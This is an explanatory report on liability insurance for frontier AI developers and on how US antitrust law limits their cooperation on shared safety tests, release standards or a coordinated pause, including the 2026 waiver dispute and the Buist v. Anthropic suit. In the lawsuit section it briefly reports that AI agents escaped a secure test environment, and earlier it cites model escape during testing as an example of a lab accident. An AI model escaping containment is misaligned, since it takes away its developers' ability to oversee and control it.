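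This works only if the insurer can tell whether A has the safeguard. If A is fully insured and pays a $10 million premium either way, it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. If inspectors would recognise the safeguard only some of the time, A buys it when that chance is at least 60%, because a 60% chance of saving $5 million is worth the safeguard's $3 million price. The insurer could instead make A pay the first part of any loss, but without inspection that part would have to be at least $600 million before A would buy the safeguard. A simpler solution is to refuse cover until A installs it. Insurers against cyberattacks do this when they require customers to use more than a password to log in.

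The start-up with $200 million would not choose to buy this insurance, because full cover costs $10 million a year. Without insurance, it expects to lose only $2 million a year, since bankruptcy would wipe out the rest of its debt. If the law required full cover, the safeguard would save the start-up $5 million instead of $1 million, so it would pay for the safeguard. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. If a developer cannot be made to pay for harm to strangers, it has no liability for that harm to insure.

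### Whether insurers reduce harm in practice

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Insurers can help most when a company's existing incentives to prevent harm are poor. Customers already punish a chatbot that makes frequent mistakes, so insurers can add little. Developers have weaker incentives to prevent catastrophic harm to strangers, because they are racing for market share, rivals can copy one another's safety research, founders tend to be overconfident, and one company's disaster could damage the whole industry.

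Insurers are more likely to use this opportunity if they have a few large clients. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialist insurers tend to do better than general ones, and mutuals, which their policyholders own, do best. Clear and strict liability also helps, because an insurer can then reduce claims only by preventing harm, not by helping its client hide evidence of carelessness. A single insurer has more reason to invest in safety research, since no competitor can copy the results. Under a negligence rule, however, a single insurer could also gain by keeping industry standards low.

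Trout's case studies test a narrower ability, pricing rare disasters. In 1981, nuclear insurers' premiums implied one serious reactor accident every 400 reactor-years, while a government study had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review found the insurers' figure more accurate. Cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in 2017, despite two major attacks. Insurers did much worse with dangers they had not thought of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion, they had included terrorism in ordinary policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

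An insurer can collect enough in premiums to cover its claims without making any client safer. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors, argue that most of what people call regulation by insurance only offsets some of the carelessness that insurance itself creates. They also point out that insurers have a weak incentive to make a client safer, because a competitor can then win that client with a lower premium.

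Several studies that Trout cites support them. Researchers found that car insurance made drivers less careful, that insurers of company directors often did little to prevent misconduct, and that insurers coached employers to avoid discrimination suits more than to improve their workplaces. In cyber insurance, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price, enforced their security requirements inconsistently and routinely reimbursed ransoms. CSIS accepts this account and says the cause was that insurers could not see inside their customers' systems.

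Other evidence is more encouraging. American drivers who let insurers monitor them were safer than average to begin with and became 30% safer still. Studies of pollution find that insurance can reduce catastrophic spills, though it sometimes increases small, frequent ones. Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be effective. Overall, the evidence gives little reason to expect ordinary business insurance to make AI safer, but a specialist insurer with a few frontier developers as clients might.

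### What insurers offered AI companies in 2026

During 2026, ordinary insurers secured the right to exclude AI from their policies. More than 60 insurers filed to exclude AI-related damage, and CSIS cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests. W. R. Berkley proposed an exclusion that would bar any claim over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A standard exclusion for generative AI, which insurers can add to their general liability policies, took effect on 1 January. In July, its publisher confirmed that it was drafting another for AI agents. Some insurers may never use these exclusions. AIG said it had no current plans to do so.

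Many older policies do not mention AI, so they may still cover it. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurers' research group, examined 112 combinations of AI risk and type of business policy. Insurers offered full cover for 13, limited cover for 9 and none for the other 90.

Specialists sell a limited amount of explicit AI cover. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, offers up to $50 million. Munich Re pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Google has arranged with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re to provide cover through its cloud service. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* describes this arrangement as an exception.

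Frontier developers can buy more insurance, though far less than they might owe. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in late 2025, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. If OpenAI's cover had applied to a $1 billion loss with a 1% yearly chance, halving that chance would have cut the fair premium, which equals the insurer's expected payout, by only $1.5 million a year. The developer's own expected loss would have fallen by another $3.5 million a year, but it would have had to account for that saving itself because the premium would not reflect it.

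Insurers mainly fear that one fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of losses at once. They can normally pay for one customer's fire with the premiums of customers whose buildings did not burn, but that fails if every customer relies on the same faulty model. They also cannot see how most customers use AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) therefore recommends licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose findings insurers could use to set premiums.

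A developer remains liable for harm that its insurance policy excludes. A company that can pay the damages itself still has full reason to be careful, and may be more careful than it would be with cover. One that cannot pay lacks that incentive and has no insurer to inspect it.

### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

Congress faced a similar shortage of insurance for nuclear power in the 1950s. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor owners buy insurance and promised government money for losses above their coverage. Insurers pooled their funds to provide the coverage, through what is now American Nuclear Insurers. A 1975 amendment made reactor owners pay much of the cost of each other's accidents. Congress has extended the Act to 2065.

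The amounts below have applied since January 2024.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| **The site's own policy** | American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million |
| **The shared layer** | The owners of all the reactors, after an accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or nearly $16 billion in total |
| **Anything above that** | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No fixed amount |

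Suppose an accident caused $5 billion of damage. The site's policy would pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the roughly 95 reactors in the scheme would owe the rest, about $47 million per reactor. They would pay in instalments, because the law limits the charge to about $25 million per reactor a year. The law also caps the owners' total liability at the sum of the first two layers, about $16 billion, so they have no financial reason under the Act to prevent damage beyond that amount.

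American Nuclear Insurers inspects nuclear plants and charges more for those with worse engineering. The shared layer of insurance gives every owner a stake in the others' safety, but owners pay into it only after a disaster. Trout notes that they did not police each other effectively until Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums to a mutual insurer in advance. The possibility of having to pay later seems to have been too weak an incentive.

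The Act would need changes to suit AI. CSIS points out that the United States has few reactors, all in known locations and regulated by one agency, whereas a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. Officials would find it harder to decide when such losses amounted to a single disaster, and which companies should pay. The comparison with nuclear power works better for an accident inside a laboratory, such as a model that escapes during testing, because one developer is clearly responsible.

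### Compulsory insurance through a mutual

In an AI Frontiers essay, the Institute for Law and AI prefers compulsory insurance to verifiers that developers choose and pay, because an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a risk. This advantage is smaller for rare disasters, since an underwriter who charges too little may collect bonuses for ten years and leave before anyone files a claim. Developers would also choose among insurers, as they choose among verifiers. Requiring insurers to hold enough capital for bad years reduces the danger that they will charge too little. An insurer could also hire its own verifiers, so that the developer being inspected neither picks nor pays them.

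If the law required many companies to carry modest cover and let insurers exclude catastrophes, Trout expects that insurers would exclude them and that the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. Trout would instead require only frontier developers to insure, with cover of perhaps $2 billion or more against named catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers could not exclude these catastrophes, and a developer's own subsidiary would not count as an insurer.

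After talking with insurers, Trout expected that hardly any would sell cover much above $500 million. Trout therefore proposed that government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten that if they didn't, it would make insurers pool their funds and charge a higher price.

A mutual insurer could change what A and B want from each other. Suppose five developers own one in equal shares. If A skips a test and causes a $1 billion loss, the other four pay $800 million of it between them. This gives them a financial reason to want A to run the test, and they can use the mutual to insist on it by inspecting A, raising A's premium or refusing to cover A. Neither A nor a newcomer could lawfully operate without cover. Reputation alone doesn't provide this combination of a shared loss and a penalty on the careless company. The mutual could also fund safety research that no developer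 would fund alone.

The mutual's members would still be competitors, so they might refuse to insure a newcomer, or overcharge it, to protect their own sales. They might also agree on lax rules, because the mutual's losses stop at the policy limit. If the limit were $2 billion and a catastrophe cost $1 trillion, the mutual would pay 0.2% of the damage. Trout thinks developers would take few extra precautions if the limit were higher. That is plausible when the same safeguard prevents both small and large disasters, but not when a safeguard only keeps a disaster from growing. Government would have to review the mutual's terms and keep its own power to intervene.

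Other schemes would cover part of the harm above the limit. A developer could issue catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn a regular return but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a licence. Trout (2024) proposes that government insure disasters too large for private insurers and charge developers according to the risk they create. No government could pay out after a disaster such as human extinction, so the premium for that risk would work only as a tax.

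## What antitrust law lets competitors agree on

An industry inspection body, a mutual insurer and a coordinated pause all require developers A and B to agree on how they will run their businesses. Antitrust law aims to stop agreements between competitors that leave customers worse off, and it has no general exception for safety. Developers have a good deal of room to cooperate on tests and research, but very little to agree on when to release a model.

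### How a court judges an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, because every contract restricts somebody and a literal reading would outlaw most business contracts.

A court first asks whether there was an agreement. If developer A decides on its own to hold back a model for two months, and developer B sees this and does the same, neither has broken section 1 of the Sherman Act. If their chief executives agreed on the delay over dinner, both could be liable. An agreement doesn't have to be in writing, and a court can infer one from meetings and messages. Public statements are harder to classify. The plaintiffs in Buist v. Anthropic allege that AI executives' public calls to slow down amounted to an agreement.

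The court then decides how closely to examine the agreement. Under the per se rule, it condemns some kinds of agreement without weighing their effects, because they almost always harm competition. Agreements to fix prices, divide customers or restrict output usually fall under this rule. Most others fall under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or slowing innovation. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

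The legal test a court applies often decides the case. Suppose developers A and B build a shared set of tests for biological weapons risks. Under the rule of reason, they can argue that sharing halves the cost and lets customers compare models. If they instead agree that neither will release a model before March, a court may treat this as a restriction on output and refuse to consider their reasons.

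According to Felstead, the Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all bring antitrust cases, but only the Department of Justice can bring criminal ones. A private plaintiff who wins collects three times its loss. If customers proved that an unlawful delay had cost them $100 million, A and B would owe $300 million, and the customers could collect all of it from A if B could not pay.

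### Why safety is a weak defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers, which had 69,000 members, adopted a rule in 1964 against competing on price. Engineers could not quote a fee for a client to compare with others until the client had chosen an engineer, and they had to withdraw if the client insisted on comparing fees first. The government sued in 1972. The society replied that bidding would push engineers to offer the lowest price, do inferior work and endanger the public.

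In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the society's ban on competitive bidding without asking whether bidding made buildings less safe. It held that the rule of reason concerns only how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for the public, because Congress had already decided that it was. The Court said an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", since badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can cause serious harm. An individual engineer could still refuse to discuss a fee before understanding the job, but engineers could not agree to refuse.

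AI developers have a serious problem because their argument for cooperating is much like the engineering society's. A and B want to agree on a two-month test because competition tempts each of them to skip it. In court, they would be arguing that competition makes their products dangerous, and the society lost when it made that defence.

A better argument is that the agreement improves competition. Customers can't inspect a model themselves, so a shared test with published results would show them which models are safer and let developers compete on safety. This argument works much better for a common test than for a promise to delay a release.

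Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient with frontier AI because the dangers are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not customers. But the 1978 opinion leaves little room for such leniency, since the Court was already considering products that harm "the public at large". *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, quotes one expert who thinks the decision arguably prevents even the federal agencies from weighing safety against lost competition.

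### Shared tests and incident reports

Developers take the least legal risk when they develop testing methods together. A court would ask whether their discussions revealed commercially sensitive information, such as prices or release dates, and whether each developer remained free to use other tests. Felstead doubts that testing each other's models, sharing incident reports or jointly building models for safety research would raise serious antitrust concerns, and thinks most such work would probably survive the rule of reason. Developers could lower the risk further by publishing their methods, sending safety engineers rather than sales staff to meetings, and deciding independently how to respond to bad results.

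Incident reports need more care because some of them can also reveal a developer's commercial plans. For example, a warning that one developer's unreleased model can design a toxin can show a competitor what that developer is about to sell and when. Competitors who know each other's plans can compete less hard without agreeing to do so. A court would therefore ask whether the competitor needed each detail to deal with the danger. Before passing on the warning, a neutral body could remove the developer's name, the release date and anything else the competitor did not need.

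Felstead raises a similar concern that access to unreleased models could let a competitor infer commercial plans. The problem did not arise when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, because those models were already on sale.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange technical signs of a cyberattack or ways to defend against one. The exemption could cover a report that hackers had tried to steal a developer's model weights, but probably not a report that the developer's model could design a toxin. The Act has an expiry date, so developers would need to check that it was still in force. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill to protect cooperation on AI security more broadly.

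### Joint safety research

A court would ask whether a joint research project achieves something the developers could not have achieved as well alone, and whether it leaves them a reason to compete on safety. American carmakers got into legal trouble over the second question.

The federal government had encouraged carmakers to cooperate on devices that reduce exhaust fumes. In January 1969, the Justice Department accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association of using this cooperation to delay the devices. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the alleged delays began as early as 1953. According to the court opinion reproduced by vLex, the department accused the companies of eliminating competition in developing, making and installing the equipment, and in buying patents on it. Carmakers have less reason to hurry if they all introduce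 a device in the same year, because none can win customers by being first.

The companies settled that October through a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding. They admitted nothing and paid no fine. The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.* (1982) explains that the decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. Twelve years later, the companies and the department were still in court over whether they had followed the right procedure to let the decree lapse.

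Despite the settlement, private plaintiffs across the country were suing the companies for triple damages by April 1970, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Equip* (1970).

Because the government's case never went to trial, the decree is better evidence of what concerns prosecutors than of what the law forbids. AI developers can reduce those concerns by continuing their own safety research alongside the joint project and by leaving each participant free to use and advertise a discovery as soon as it is ready.

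Federal guidelines issued in 2000 offered a further safeguard by presuming a joint research project lawful if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. With five leading developers, A and B could have met this condition as long as the other three did comparable work, but a project that included all five could not have.

### A common release standard

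A release standard carries more antitrust risk because it affects what each developer can sell. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to product standards because they can benefit buyers, for example by assuring them that a boiler is unlikely to explode. Courts would ask whether the standard rests on objective evidence, whether companies that compete with its authors had a fair say, and what happens to a company that doesn't comply.

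The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes how a company used a safety code against a rival. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. In 1971 it lost an important customer to a newcomer, Hydrolevel, whose device included a time delay.

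One of McDonnell & Miller's vice presidents was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay met the code. The chairman then wrote the society's reply, which in effect declared such devices unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. Hydrolevel eventually sold everything but its lawsuit for salvage value. The Court held the society liable because the men had acted with its apparent authority, whether or not they had meant to benefit the society.

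In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), a manufacturer wanted the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt into law, to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit and their allies packed the annual meeting of the private association that writes the code with new members, who voted the proposal down by 394 to 390. A jury awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million before the damages were tripled, according to Judge Lumbard's appeals court opinion. The steel companies had followed the association's voting rules, but the Supreme Court still upheld the finding of liability because the rules had failed to keep members with a financial interest from deciding the outcome.

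An AI standards body would run the same risk if one developer's employees could decide whether a competitor's filter was good enough. It could reduce that risk by having independent staff interpret the standard, balancing votes between developers and others, and allowing appeals.

Antitrust law also limits the private penalties that AI developers can use to make cheating unprofitable. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had twice refused to approve its burner after tests that were not objective, and that gas companies in the association would not supply gas for unapproved burners. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described a per se violation. AI developers could probably withhold their seal of approval from a newcomer that failed a fair test. They would take a much greater risk if they persuaded cloud companies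 to stop selling the newcomer computing power.

Competitors can also break antitrust law by agreeing not to do better than a standard requires. In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over an arrangement with Daimler about diesel cars. These cars inject a fluid called AdBlue to remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust, and a larger tank lets a car use more of it between refills. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and refill distances. Each company then knew that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the arrangement.

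The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' cooperation, such as their work on a standard filler neck for the tank and on the quality of the fluid. AI developers can make a similar distinction by agreeing only on minimum precautions and leaving each developer free to do more. If A and B agreed to test for two months and no longer, they would repeat the carmakers' mistake.

European law is somewhat more open to arguments about benefits than American law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it allows an exception for those that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and do not eliminate competition. A developer could present a safer model as progress, but would find it harder to rely on benefits to people who do not use the model,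 because the exception refers to consumers.

Under either system, an outcome standard carries less risk than a fixed delay. If a standard allows at most 5 successful attacks in 1,000, A still has an incentive to meet it sooner and beat B to market. A rule that every model must wait two months removes that incentive. Stronger commitments also carry more risk. If A and B bind themselves to hold back any model that fails, a court could see this as an agreement about what each may sell, even if the test is objective.

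### An agreement to pause

An agreement to stop developing or releasing models is the riskiest form of cooperation under antitrust law, because it resembles the output restrictions that courts treat as illegal per se. In two articles, Felstead assesses the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett described.

| Version | Have the developers agreed with each other? | Antitrust risk |
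|---|---|---|
| **Each developer pauses by choice** | No | Low |
| **The developers sign a contract** | Yes | High, and a court could condemn it per se |
| **Each developer signs with the same auditor** | Arguably, because one developer's failed test stops the others | Lower than for a contract, but still substantial |
| **A law requires the pause** | No | None for complying |

Felstead points out that the measures that make a pause effective also help a plaintiff prove there was an agreement. Competing developers need firm commitments, notice of each other's failed tests, inspections and a penalty for cheating, all of which leave evidence of what they agreed. If the developers drop these measures to avoid a lawsuit, they return to the prisoner's dilemma.

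Using a shared auditor might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied it to limits on televised college football because teams have to agree on some rules before they can play. Felstead thinks developers could argue by analogy if the auditor were independent and the tests left it no discretion. But the comparison is strained, since developers can each sell a model without agreeing on anything. The Court also struck down the football limits, even under the rule of reason.

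Conditional promises can also create antitrust risk. In an essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This states only what one company would do, but if another developer replied that it accepted, a plaintiff could present the exchange as an agreement. The FTC can also act against an invitation to collude that nobody accepts.

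OpenAI made a related promise in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but that the other project would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's help. Carrying out the promise might therefore create an agreement to restrict output.

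A pause would be easier to defend if it had a narrow trigger and a short time limit, and if each developer decided independently when to resume. The threat of years of litigation and triple damages would remain, and that may be enough for a company's lawyers to advise against pausing. A statute requiring the pause would largely solve the problem, because developers who obey a law are not conspiring with each other.

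### What the existing protections leave out

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which expanded a 1984 law, protects joint research from the per se rule. Courts must instead apply the rule of reason to people who make or carry out a contract for a joint venture that the Act covers. Partners who notify the Justice Department and the FTC can also limit their potential damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, instead of three times that amount.

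Felstead thinks the Act would probably protect developers who design attack tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. It does not protect cooperation without a contract. It also excludes agreements to divide a market, exchanges of price or marketing information that the project does not reasonably need, and agreements that restrict how a partner markets or provides its products. An agreement to pause would probably fall under the last exclusion. The Act would therefore probably protect A and B while they develop a test, but not if they agree to withhold a model that fails it.

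A 2004 statute extended similar protection to bodies that write standards. To qualify, a body must use open and balanced procedures, seek consensus and allow appeals. An association run only by the largest developers would probably have to include other interested parties to qualify. The statute protects the body but not the companies that take part in it, so A and B could still face the per se rule and triple damages if they used a standard to restrict competition.

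Companies are also immune from antitrust liability when they petition government, even if the law they want would hurt their competitors. A and B may jointly ask Congress to make every frontier developer run a two-month test. They may not use the campaign as cover for agreeing to run the test in the meantime. In *Allied Tube*, the steel companies argued that influencing the electrical code was a way to influence legislation, because many governments adopt the code. The Court refused them immunity because the association was a private body whose members had a financial interest in the code's content. Developers who write a private standard in the hope that a state will adopt it are in a similar position.

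Competitors could also coordinate under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President consult industry representatives and approve voluntary agreements that help provide for national defence. Companies then have a defence to antitrust claims over actions they take to carry out such an agreement. This works only if the government is willing to sponsor the agreement and the agreement has a defence purpose.

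Until December 2024, companies could also consult guidelines from 2000 that explained how the Justice Department and the FTC assessed cooperation between competitors. The agencies then withdrew them because they "no longer provide reliable guidance to the public", according to Mondaq's *DOJ, FTC Seek Public Comment on Restoring Guidelines Governing Competitor Collaborations*. The Sherman Act and the court decisions did not change, but companies lost a plain account of how prosecutors would apply them.

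On 23 February 2026, the FTC and DOJ asked for public comments on replacement guidelines. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* reports that the agencies told companies to consult the statutes and case law in the meantime. According to Cadwalader's *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment*, the topics they raised included algorithmic pricing and information sharing. Felstead writes that several commenters asked for protection for AI safety work. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were still revising the guidelines in July. In November, most experts in the Chamber's survey still wanted guidance on AI safety cooperation.

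Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a particular plan without waiting for new guidelines. The department can reply that it has no present intention to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A favourable letter is reassuring, but the department can change its mind, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue.

No frontier developer had asked for such a letter when Felstead wrote in 2025. Felstead suggests that developers may fear the third reply, which would give them no guidance and make them worry about an investigation. One expert in the Chamber's survey thought that letters issued promptly could reassure companies and set limits on what they do. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures allow developers more joint safety work than the debate over a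 waiver suggests.

In September 2026, a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A request for a business review letter would give enforcers a specific plan to judge. A and B would do best to begin with shared tests or incident reports, since a pause is the kind of agreement the department usually prosecutes.

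## The dispute over an antitrust exemption for AI safety

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive publicly asked the US government for an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's chief executive replied that his company would not wait for one. Within a week, customers had sued both companies. The dispute concerns both whether the law needs to change and whether companies that want to slow down together deserve the government's help.

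### What Amodei asked for and how OpenAI replied

The second step of the plan Amodei published on 12 September is to set common safety standards and limit the pace of AI, which would need government support. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he wanted the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them. Officials would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but would not have to take part.

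The waiver would only let developers A and B discuss how fast AI should advance, but the plan also requires them to agree on a limit and keep to it, which restricts what each can sell. It is also unclear who could grant such a waiver. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but they can't waive the right of customers and state attorneys general to sue. Protection from those suits takes an act of Congress or a voluntary agreement that the President approves under section 708 of the Defense Production Act.

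Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly welcomed Amodei's proposals on the day he made them. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation, and the day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

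Amodei and Altman may not have disagreed about the law. Altman wrote that OpenAI could "begin the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption. That work could involve only shared tests and outside evaluators. Amodei wanted the exemption for talks that might lead to slower development, which carry much greater legal risk.

Anthropic had asked for less than an exemption in 2024. In a submission to a US government agency that Felstead quotes, it wanted regulators to publish guidance on what safety coordination existing law allowed.

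### What the subscribers allege in Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as users in Florida and California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

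The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. Stan quotes their claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In the plaintiffs' account, Amodei's essay was the offer, the other executives' replies were the acceptance, and Lehane's statement confirmed that the companies were already working together. The plaintiffs have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings.

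The plaintiffs also cite the request for a waiver as evidence. They argue that Amodei would not have asked for one unless he understood that the companies were coordinating, and that continuing to coordinate without one shows intent. No agency had ordered the companies to slow down, and Congress had not exempted them.

The alleged harm is that subscribers get less for their money. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month, and slower progress makes each subscription worth $1 a month less. Over six months, subscribers would lose $60 million, and the companies would owe $180 million because antitrust damages are tripled.

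The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they do not need to. If a court found that the companies had agreed to restrict output, it could hold the agreement illegal per se, whatever its motive. Under the 1978 engineers case, public safety would not be a defence even if the court used the rule of reason.

They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. He shares some of Amodei's fears but opposes letting the companies decide among themselves how to respond.

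### Where the case is weak

The companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment the day after the filing. Their most obvious defence is that they never agreed to anything. Felstead cites *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which the Supreme Court threw out a case against telephone companies because customers had shown only that the companies behaved alike, not that they had an agreement. The subscribers have more than parallel behaviour, since executives answered each other in public and Lehane confirmed direct contact. But executives can approve of a proposal without promising to carry it out.

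The terms of the alleged deal are also hard to identify. Amodei committed Anthropic only to admitting outside evaluators, Altman made no promise about speed, and Musk's statement was only three words long. According to an article in Lawfare, Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The September statements specified none of these. An agreement can be unlawful without being detailed, but the subscribers still have to show what the companies agreed to do.

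The waiver request could even help the defence, because a company that asks for permission to coordinate may not have started coordinating, and the law protects requests to government. A court could still consider the request as evidence of what Amodei believed, but it would be a poor substitute for evidence of a promise.

Damages would also be hard to prove. The subscribers sued six days after the essay appeared, so an agreement had little time to make any product worse. To prove even a $1 loss, they would have to show how good the models would have been without the agreement. A developer can also slow down for its own reasons, as OpenAI did in September when it paused training after its agents escaped a secure test environment. Their request for an injunction avoids part of this problem, because a plaintiff can get one by showing a threat of future harm.

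The several weeks of work that Lehane mentioned are the biggest risk to the companies in this case. The plaintiffs have little if the companies discussed only test methods, but they could have the evidence they lack if the companies discussed release dates or how much computing power to use. A judge who allowed the case to continue would normally let the plaintiffs demand emails and question executives under oath, so even a weak lawsuit could discourage companies from talking to each other.

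### Whether the developers want safety or protection from competitors

On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said this was his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

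The administration has also accused the companies of "moat-digging", business slang for creating barriers to keep competitors out. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This exemption would go much further than the narrow waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay.

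Ferguson's suspicion makes most sense when regulation and an exemption are combined. If A and B merely agreed to slow down, a newcomer, C, could catch up. But if a law also made C follow a standard that A and B had written together, A and B could choose one that suited them. For example, a safety programme costing $50 million a year would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earned $50 billion a year, but half if it earned $100 million.

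However, safety also requires a standard that binds C, because C could otherwise undercut every company that ran the test. The fact that a rule applies to newcomers therefore doesn't show whether its supporters want safety or protection from competition. Better evidence comes from who wrote the rule, whether the cost of complying rises with the danger of a company's models, and whether C can comply by a cheaper method.

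The leading company has the most to gain from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position. Karpf points out that when Amodei published his essay, Anthropic had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was explaining why developers, none of whom would want to slow down alone, would accept the plan. But an antitrust lawyer could quote the same words as evidence that the plan would suspend competition.

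In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, a Washington Monthly article, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also set out how the companies can structure safety talks until the federal government offers better leadership. The developers' own history supports part of this criticism. They have shared warnings and tested each other's models without an exemption, and none had asked for a business review letter when Felstead wrote in 2025. But this is poor evidence of bad faith, because lawyers often advise companies to avoid uncertain risks, and nothing the developers had done so far was as risky as agreeing on a speed limit for AI development.

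In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether existing principles were good enough for AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, or whether the companies needed an exemption or guidance. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. Only one of the seven experts the Chamber quotes was open to an exemption, and that expert feared a "slippery slope" if companies coordinated without an exemption or guidance.

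The experts had different reasons for opposing an exemption. One noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competition. Others doubted that Congress would write a good law or thought new technology would soon make it obsolete. Another wanted government to regulate AI directly because the major developers had shown that their incentives did not protect the public. These answers don't show that a coordinated slowdown would be lawful, and some experts might be content for antitrust law to prevent one.

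### How each reform would work

| Reform | What it would protect | Who could still sue |
|---|---|---|
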